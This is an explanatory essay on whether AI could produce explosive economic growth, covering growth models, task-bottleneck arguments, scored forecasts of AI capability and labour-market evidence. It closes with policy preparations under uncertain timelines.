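How well people could live on the remaining work would depend on how much customers spent on it. Suppose that wages are now 60% of income, that AI raises output tenfold, and that people earn wages only from work that customers refuse to give to machines. If customers spend 5% of their income on such work, total wages would be about 17% lower than today. If they spend 10%, total wages would be two-thirds higher. Restrepo's limit on wages would not apply to this work, because no amount of computing power could replace a worker whom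 customers want for being human.

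## Whether the last unautomated tasks would hold back growth

Any tasks that machines cannot do, or that people refuse to give them, may limit the output of the whole economy. Economists on both sides agree that a fully automated economy could grow explosively, but they disagree about how fast the economy would grow while machines did 90% or 99% of the work, and how long that stage would last.

### How growth could become explosive

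Economists often describe an economy's yearly output *Y* with the formula

*Y* = *Z* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

where *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, *L* is the number of workers and *Z* is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of only 23%. Doubling capital and workers together doubles output, but nobody can double the number of people by investing more money.

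AI that can do any job removes this limit, because investors can buy more AI workers. Suppose that each one costs *c* dollars and that the economy has total wealth *W* to divide between AI workers and other capital. Output is highest when 70% goes to AI workers, so that *L* = 0.7*W*/*c* and *K* = 0.3*W*. Ignoring human workers, who would soon be a tiny part of the workforce, the formula becomes

*Y* = *Z* × (0.3*W*)^0.3 × (0.7*W*/*c*)^0.7 = (0.54 × *Z*/*c*^0.7) × *W*

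The exponents on *W* add up to 1, so doubling wealth doubles output, and returns no longer diminish. The part in brackets is the yearly output per dollar of capital, which is *A* in the growth formula *g* = *sA* − *δ*.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put numbers into this model. They set *Z* to match the American economy in 2019 and assumed that an AI worker needs 10^15 operations a second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. That much computing power cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Under these assumptions, each dollar of wealth produces about $1.51 a year, so if people invest a fifth of output, the economy grows by about 30% a year (0.2 × 1.51).

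This result is sensitive to its assumptions. The table changes one at a time and keeps investment at a fifth of output.

| Assumption | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Original figures, ignoring wear | 30% |
| Equipment loses 30% of its value each year | About 0% |
| An AI worker needs 10^16 operations a second | 6% |
| Each AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 7% |

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that doubling the investment rate to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would make up for the wear. The price of computing power was also halving about every two and a half years. Ten years of that would cut an AI worker's computing cost to a sixteenth, more than enough to offset the second or third row. But it would raise the last row only to 8%, because the robot accounts for nearly all the cost there. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on cheap robots as well as cheap computing.

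So far the model holds technology constant. If AI also does research, a richer economy can pay for more research, which makes it richer still. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25% (2^0.32), after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An economy that doubled its wealth and its research would produce 2.5 times as much, and its next doubling would take less time.

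Growth keeps accelerating if the exponent on the inputs that people can accumulate plus 0.32 is greater than 1. Today that exponent is roughly 0.3, for capital alone, so the total is 0.62 and growth doesn't keep accelerating. If investors could buy workers too, the total would be 1.32 and growth would keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar happened for much of history, when larger populations had more ideas and better technology fed more people. That feedback loop weakened once people stopped having more children as they got richer.

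Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite by a certain date, which is impossible. They are better evidence that growth would speed up than of by how much.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. If AI can do nearly all human work this century, they put the chance of such a year before 2100 between 33% and 66%, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They reached these odds after examining nine objections. They give five of these a 10–33% chance each of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1–10% chance each.

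If each of the first five objections had a 20% chance of holding and each of the other four had a 5% chance, the chance that all nine fail would be only 27%, assuming they were independent. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are related, as Moll and Imas's five conditions are, because AI that could get around one obstacle could probably get around others.

### The bottleneck formula

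The case for slower growth starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries that become much more productive, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while spending shifts to services that are hard to speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

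A simple formula shows how tight this limit is. Suppose that production consists of many equally important tasks and that workers are spread evenly across them. With elasticity of substitution *e*, output is

*Y* = (average of *x*^((*e*−1)/*e*) over all tasks)^(*e*/(*e*−1))

where *x* is the amount of each task that gets done. At the start, every *x* is 1, so output is 1.

Machines now take over all tasks except a share *s*, and do them in unlimited amounts for free. When *e* is below 1, the exponent (*e*−1)/*e* is negative, so the terms for these tasks fall to zero. The workers all move to the remaining tasks, where *x* rises to 1/*s*. This gives

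*Y* = (*s* × (1/*s*)^((*e*−1)/*e*))^(*e*/(*e*−1)) = *s*^(−1/(1−*e*))

If *e* is 0, the tasks cannot replace one another, and output rises to 1/*s* times its original level. Automating half of the tasks then doubles output, because twice as many people work on the other half. The table shows the rise in output and, in brackets, the annual growth rate if the change takes 20 years.

| Tasks automated | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.7 |
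|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times (3.5%) | 2.7 times (5.1%) | 4 times (7.2%) | 10 times (12.2%) |
| 90% | 10 times (12.2%) | 27 times (17.9%) | 100 times (25.9%) | 2,150 times (47%) |
| 99% | 100 times (25.9%) | 720 times (38.9%) | 10,000 times (58.5%) | 4.6 million times (115%) |

Both sides use this mathematics. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same formula to argue that growth could be explosive even if people still did a tenth of all tasks. Cautious economists can point to the top row, where free and unlimited machine labour in half of all tasks adds only a few percentage points to annual growth if *e* is low.

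The timing of automation matters just as much. If *e* is 0 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, annual output growth rises from 1% in the first year to 2% halfway through, 11% when the human share of tasks falls from 10% to 9%, and 100% when it falls from 2% to 1%. But if machines take over 2% of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can grow steadily in this way as it approaches full automation, with about two-thirds of income still going to workers. Growth can therefore stay steady for a century even if automation is rapid throughout.

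The formula gives an upper limit on the gain from automation alone, and several of its assumptions are too generous. Real machines cost money, and their supply is limited. If they did ten times as much of each task as people had done, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation, which rules out most of the larger numbers in the table. Workers also cannot all move at once to jobs they have never done.

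The formula also leaves out new technology, which makes it too pessimistic. For example, it doesn't include the gains from an AI-designed tool that makes a nurse or an electrician twice as productive. It also doesn't specify how long the growth takes. A tenfold rise means growth of 12.2% a year if it takes 20 years, but only 2.9% a year if it takes 80.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to replace some of these assumptions with evidence from American history. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

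Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with data on output and incomes, and assumed an elasticity of 0.3. They found that machines had improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. The main benefit of automation came from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost.

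They then simulated the future in a model where automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation.

| Scenario | Growth in income per person | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve as they have in private business | 2% now, 2.5% by 2075 | Depends on whether people keep some tasks |
| Machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Explodes before 2060, unless people keep some tasks |

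In the slower scenario, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%. In May, Jones (2026) presented newer simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that raise growth in the faster scenario to 13% by 2040.

Over the next few decades, growth in these futures depends almost entirely on how fast machines improve. In the slower scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything. But in the long run, growth explodes if machines take over everything, whereas if people keep 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

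The evidence behind the slower scenario is less solid than its smooth path suggests. In the case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, Jones and Tonetti give a rough test of whether growth will explode. It will do so if

0.5% + 1.43 × *x* > 3%

where *x* is the yearly rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, 1.43 is 1/(1 − *e*), and 3% is the economy's total growth rate. Since 1950, *x* has been about 1.7%, which makes the left side 2.9%. The American economy therefore sits almost exactly on the dividing line, and a small error in ChatGPT's estimates could put it on either side. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the advantage of machines could be as low as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. Near the line, though, growth would accelerate slowly in either case, so the forecast for the next few decades is sturdier than the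 one for the distant future.

The faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2% in about 2020, roughly twice the actual rate, so its dates are already too early. Yet Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls even this scenario too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Many technologists expect AI to learn nearly every remaining task within a few years, a possibility Jones and Tonetti don't consider.

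Jones's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by less than a fifth assumes that the people replaced would do no other work. In his and Tonetti's version, cognitive work is a third of GDP. If everyone replaced moved to physical work and doubled the number of people doing it, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%. That is more than twice his estimate, though still modest for such an extreme change.

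### Which tasks might stay slow

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for holding back growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. But he expects growth to accelerate once machines can do such work, so slow progress in robotics would mainly delay a growth explosion. How long the delay lasts depends partly on whether AI can design better robots and partly on how fast factories can build them.

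Physical limits such as energy and land would eventually end explosive growth, but they look too distant to prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that the economy could grow roughly a hundredfold before it ran into either limit, even with no gains in efficiency. At 30% a year, that would take about 18 years. The ultimate limits on computing are even further away.

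The speed of construction is a more serious limit. Growth of 30% a year would mean doubling the supply of power plants, chip factories and robots about every two and a half years, unless each became much more productive. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that record. In their model, an average delay of two years between investing money and getting a working factory would cut growth from 30% to 21%, and a four-year delay would cut it to about 18%. Those rates would still be extraordinary, but they would fall below Erdil and Besiroglu's own threshold.

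Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought much more about how capable AI will become than about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what AI workers can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need to build it. Epoch AI knows of only one public example that starts from explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double within weeks.

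If Binder is right, the physics of solar power doesn't rule out growth far above 30%. But his design assumes robots are already abundant, so it can't show how long it would take to build the first hundred million of them, or the mines and factories they need. To test the explosive case properly, somebody would have to do the same calculation for robots.

Research also has slow steps. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses Aghion and colleagues' argument to warn that automating most of research is very different from automating all of it. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, an AI that designed it instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight, making it only 1.25 times as fast. AI could still help by running more trials at once, predicting which drugs will fail before anyone tests them, or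 concentrating on fields where experiments are quick, such as software. Delays from testing are therefore likely to be long in medicine and short in AI research, which may be why technologists and economists see them so differently.

Governments could also keep tasks slow by law, for example by limiting the training of large models or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out and the government gave up in the 1840s.

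That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules, because a hospital that ignored the law would lose its licence. Rules could also slow growth without banning AI. If they reserved a quarter of all tasks for people and *e* was one third, output could rise at most eightfold, or 11% a year over 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that restrictions this broad and an *e* this low could prevent explosive growth, though they think both are unlikely.

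### What to measure

The most useful number would be *x*, the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. If *e* is 0.3 and machines are plentiful, the bottleneck formula implies that growth of 10% a year requires *x* to be about 6.5%, nearly four times its average since 1950. Growth of 30% requires about 17%, or ten times the average. To measure *x* properly, researchers would have to count only tasks that machines complete from start to finish in real workplaces, leaving out those that AI merely helps with or can do only in a test.

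The elasticity matters almost as much, and economists are unsure of its value. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The higher figures measure how easily capital replaces labour, which includes firms handing new tasks to machines, so they probably overstate how easily one task replaces another. A better test would follow tasks that AI has already made cheap. If the price of translation fell by 90% and customers bought only twice as much, spending on it would fall by 80%, a sign that *e* is low. If they bought ten times as much, spending would stay the same, and translation would be a much weaker bottleneck for everything else.

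Total spending on a technology is a poor guide to this question because it combines the effects of price cuts and new uses. Telecoms' steady share of GDP, for example, could mean that people have little use for more computing power, or that each price cut led to new uses that nearly made up for lower spending on the old ones.

The share of income going to owners of capital may also indicate whether the remaining human tasks will hold back growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that share rises to 100% if machines take over every task. If people permanently keep some essential tasks, it eventually falls towards zero, because machine work becomes almost free while human work stays scarce. A rising capital share would therefore suggest that automation is overcoming the bottlenecks, although market power and taxes can also change the share.

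GDP alone could be misleading. Epoch AI notes that even full automation might coincide with lower measured growth because of how statisticians combine quantities and prices. Forecasters could also track how quickly the stock of robots, power plants and chip factories doubles. An economy cannot grow explosively for long while these take decades to double, however good its software becomes.

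## What has happened so far: forecasts scored and economic data

Enough forecasts have reached their target dates to compare technologists with economists. So far, technologists have been more accurate about what AI can do, and economists have been more accurate about growth and employment.

### Capability since early 2025

In October 2026 Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of AI progress with his own and other people's forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The table uses LEAP's figures for coding and the time horizon, and Todd's for the rest.

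| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
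| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The coding result looks worse for the experts than it was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the hard set had only 15 problems when the panel made its forecasts. A score of 14% means about two problems, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, but the benchmark's problems change over time, so that score may not be comparable with the 33%.

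The forecasts of the time horizon are a more serious miss. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so it has to double about 1.4 times to reach eight. That would take until October 2026 if it doubles every four months and until February 2027 if it doubles every seven, so all three forecasts are probably too late.

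People who follow AI closely have sometimes forecast it well. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for AI in 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were about 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software.

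Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. An advance as large as the one that took a score from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

### The miss in mathematics

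The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. A similar survey a year earlier had implied about 2050, so the expected date moved later just as the first reasoning models were appearing.

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem 21 months later. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, even when the motion starts out smooth. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the question for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean.

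The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A computer-checked proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day by using two independent tools to compare the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

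Between these two results, OpenAI released work on 372 other open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of them as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten remained unsolved.

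LEAP's experts had also expected this to take much longer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. Todd's forecast was similar, a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

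Subtracting 28 years from these researchers' other dates would still be a mistake, because they misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive as well as the speed. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem at about the same time as machines became able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI has now solved one of the problems, but it is not close to doing every task better and more cheaply.

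### The 2022 tournament

Some older forecasts can also be scored now. In the 2022 tournament where superforecasters and AI experts debated explosive growth, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, disease and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI benchmarks and competitions, and both groups had thought those results unlikely.

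| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

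The AI experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results come from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. It is therefore fairer to say that they favour the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 than by about 65 to 1, which is the figure from multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent.

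Across all the questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the group medians did no better. This gives some support to technologists who extrapolate, but also to economists, who usually forecast that growth will stay near 2%.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent,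 economic ones.

In the tournament, the forecasters who were most accurate on short-range questions had roughly the same spread of views about threats to humanity's survival as the least accurate. Short-range accuracy therefore didn't show whom to trust about the distant future. The survival questions were about catastrophe rather than growth, but the result is a reason not to assume that whoever was right about benchmarks will be right about the economy in 2040.

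### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027* contains enough detailed predictions for its authors to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measured quantity had moved, as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. In July, with more data, they gave a preliminary figure of 75%.

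The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI's estimated effect on the speed of research was also smaller than the scenario assumed, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of that effect at the start.

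The time horizon grade depends on which forecast is used. Progress was on schedule (1.04) against a typical run of the authors' model at the scenario's speed, but well behind (0.66) against their originally published curve, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on a judgement about how to average. On the February data, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% rather than 65%, though the authors consider that method worse.

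Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would move its final stretch, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which pushed the range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates predate METR's report on Anthropic, which suggested that AI's effect on research had overtaken the scenario's forecast.

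*AI 2027* had the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The scenario has therefore been one of the more accurate forecasts, even though many readers thought it wildly aggressive. On most measures, it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred in its first year.

The heads of AI companies predicted progress too early, the opposite error from most forecasters, but Todd thinks the error was small. When they said something would happen in six months, a listener who assumed six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable. Four of its five settled predictions failed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that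 AI agents would join the workforce that year.

That record is too small to give a failure rate, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Some of the failures also look more like errors of timing than others. By 2026 Spotify had announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write their own code, but Musk's prediction was much further off.

### Growth and productivity

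Todd found no large effects from AI on GDP or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion about jobs and productivity.

AI is still small compared with the economy. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July equals about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it came from customers abroad. The effect on workers' output could be larger than the companies' sales. If AI helps with 5.7% of work and people get a third more done in that time, output would be 1.9% higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, which the normal ups and downs of the economy could easily hide.

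### Jobs

Evidence about particular groups of workers is more informative than the national totals, but it conflicts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reports the best-known sign of harm. It uses records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans, to track employment from before ChatGPT's release until July 2025, with workers grouped by age and by how much of their occupation's work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

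The 13% fall is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had risen by 5%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 9%. The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. It is less able to rule out causes specific to junior staff in exposed jobs, such as technology firms having hired too many beginners during the pandemic.

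Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

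Both findings can be right. The Danish study mostly follows people who already have jobs, while the American one detects when firms stop hiring beginners. Beginners who were never hired would not appear among a firm's chatbot users. The Danish data also end in 2024, when AI models were much weaker.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked a 2017 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne against American data. Frey and Osborne had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, with lower-paid jobs generally most at risk. Between 2019 and 2024, occupations they had rated as high or moderate risk had weaker employment than low-risk ones. But the occupations where people use AI most, such as writing, programming and customer service, gained jobs and pay overall. Frey and Osborne had thought many of these relatively safe. Totals for a whole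 occupation would hide a fall among its youngest workers, so these gains don't contradict the payroll study either.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the shortfall is therefore expected growth that didn't happen. The report attributes the gap to weak hiring rather than layoffs, and suggests AI as a possible cause.

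The estimate assumes that the trend would have roughly continued without AI. But the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done much with it. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom probably explain some of the early fall. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part. Even so, 1.5 million is only about 1% of American jobs.

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink, since much of their work is routine conversation. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, and that the decline had started in rich countries as chatbots spread. The reversal has been slow, at about 2% a year. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office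 jobs, usually for less pay.

### Why a delay looks like a limit

These figures support the economists' view only slightly, because many technologists had not expected a boom by 2026 either. The lack of a boom so far doesn't contradict a forecast of explosive growth after AI can do all work. The figures are evidence against forecasts that mass unemployment or soaring output would come as soon as models became impressive.

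We can learn little from the totals at this stage, as the made-up example below shows. In the first column, AI's contribution to annual growth doubles every two years because firms are slow to adopt it but continue to do so. In the second, the contribution starts the same way but levels off because the remaining work is hard to automate.

| Year | Delay (percentage points) | Lasting limit (percentage points) |
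|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2026 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2032 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2034 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

The two economies are identical in 2026. In 2028 they differ by 0.1 points, too little to notice when growth often changes by more than half a point from one year to the next. The gap would not be obvious from GDP alone until the early 2030s.

### Three assumptions to test now

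More detailed data could distinguish the two cases sooner. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions and proposes evidence that could test each. In May it described the sceptics as "winning on points".

Acemoglu and Korinek make different assumptions about which work AI can automate. Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, where success is clear and the steps are simple, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. Korinek sees a continuous range of difficulty and expects AI to keep taking on harder tasks. AI Frontiers suggests watching wages. If pay falls for copywriters but not for nurses, teachers and tradespeople, Acemoglu is right. If wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is moving into the hard tasks. The gaps had not shrunk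 by May.

This test is weaker than it looks, because Korinek would also expect copywriters to suffer before nurses. Overall wages could look reassuring until quite late, as they do in his model with Suh. Checking whether AI can do the hard tasks from start to finish would be a more direct test.

The next assumption is about whether institutions will let firms use what AI can do. American census data showed adoption below 10% in most sectors, which fits either view, so the trend matters more than the level. Institutional barriers are weakening if use accelerates in heavily regulated fields such as health care, and holding if it stalls there while continuing to grow in software and finance. So far the overall share of work done with AI's help has grown a little faster than most forecasters expected, but that growth could have come mainly from sectors with few barriers.

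The third is whether AI can automate discovery. AI Frontiers proposes looking for research output that grows with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers. In May it found no sign of this. Patents per researcher showed no obvious change, and new drugs took as long to approve as before. Since then OpenAI has produced hundreds of mathematical results using a few hours of computing each, which is close to meeting that test, and METR has found faster progress at Anthropic. In both cases a computer can run the experiment or check the answer. Slower fields such as drug development have yet to show the same change.

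## How to prepare when experts disagree about the date

Until the early 2030s, economic data may not be able to show whether AI's effects are delayed or permanently limited, and governments have to make some decisions before then. If people can always move to harder work, the main task is to help them do so through schooling, retraining and support between jobs. If machines will eventually do everything people can, retraining will help only for a time. People will then need an income that doesn't come from wages, and governments will need taxes that don't fall mainly on labour.

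The date matters most for decisions that take a long time to pay off, such as a child's education. The economist Anton Korinek has a child who was eight in 2025 and would normally finish college in about 2039. If AGI arrives in 2050, the LEAP panel's median date, that child will have worked for about ten years by then. If it arrives by 2030, the job market that schools now prepare children for may be gone before the child grows up. In Sablik's interview *Anton Korinek* (2025), Korinek says he and his wife want their children to become "happy humans and good citizens first, rather than good workers". He would also teach every student to use AI, which is worth doing on almost any timeline.

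### Korinek's three scenarios

In his 2023 essay, Korinek argued that governments should plan for three scenarios rather than bet on a single date. In the first, business as usual, displaced workers find new and on average more productive jobs. In the other two, AI can do all human work after 20 years (in 2043) or after only five (in 2028). He was highly uncertain but gave each scenario a probability above 10%. We can't tell from this which is most likely, since any one of them could have a probability of nearly 80%. But it is enough for his argument, because a one-in-ten chance that wages will collapse within five years is too large to ignore.

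Korinek recommends stress-testing institutions against each scenario, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a crash. A pension system that depends on payroll taxes, for example, might do well under business as usual but run out of money in the other two scenarios. Teams of experts would regularly update the probability of each scenario. Governments could also start small programmes, such as a very low basic income, and expand them if necessary.

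The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $10 a month would cost about $32 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP. Paying them $1,000 a month would cost about 10%. Nobody could live on $10 a month, but the government would already have a list of recipients and a working payment system if it later had to pay more. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that many states' unemployment systems were overwhelmed during the pandemic and took months to set up emergency payments.

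Korinek doesn't appear to have published new probabilities, but his view has clearly moved towards the faster scenarios. According to the Darden School of Business, in April 2025 he shortened them to 10–20 years and two to five years, and said that if the AI companies' predictions were right, "it's crunch time now". That September he told Sablik his best guess was that the companies were "not too wrong" about their timelines. He now leads research at Anthropic. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. He and his co-authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios they published that month.

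### Which signs to watch

Korinek suggests tracking AI benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption by firms, and statistics on productivity and jobs. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, he adds financial markets and research breakthroughs, especially any that automate AI research.

In late 2026, benchmarks, investment and METR's report on Anthropic fit the five-year scenario, while light adoption and steady GDP fit business as usual. Both sets of signs could be accurate, because the economic signs come last. In Korinek's models, wages rise before they collapse, so a government that waits for wages to fall will start preparing after the disruption has begun.

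Sarma and colleagues recommend basing each decision on the relevant evidence. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while workforce programmes can respond to job losses and changes in productivity. They also want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

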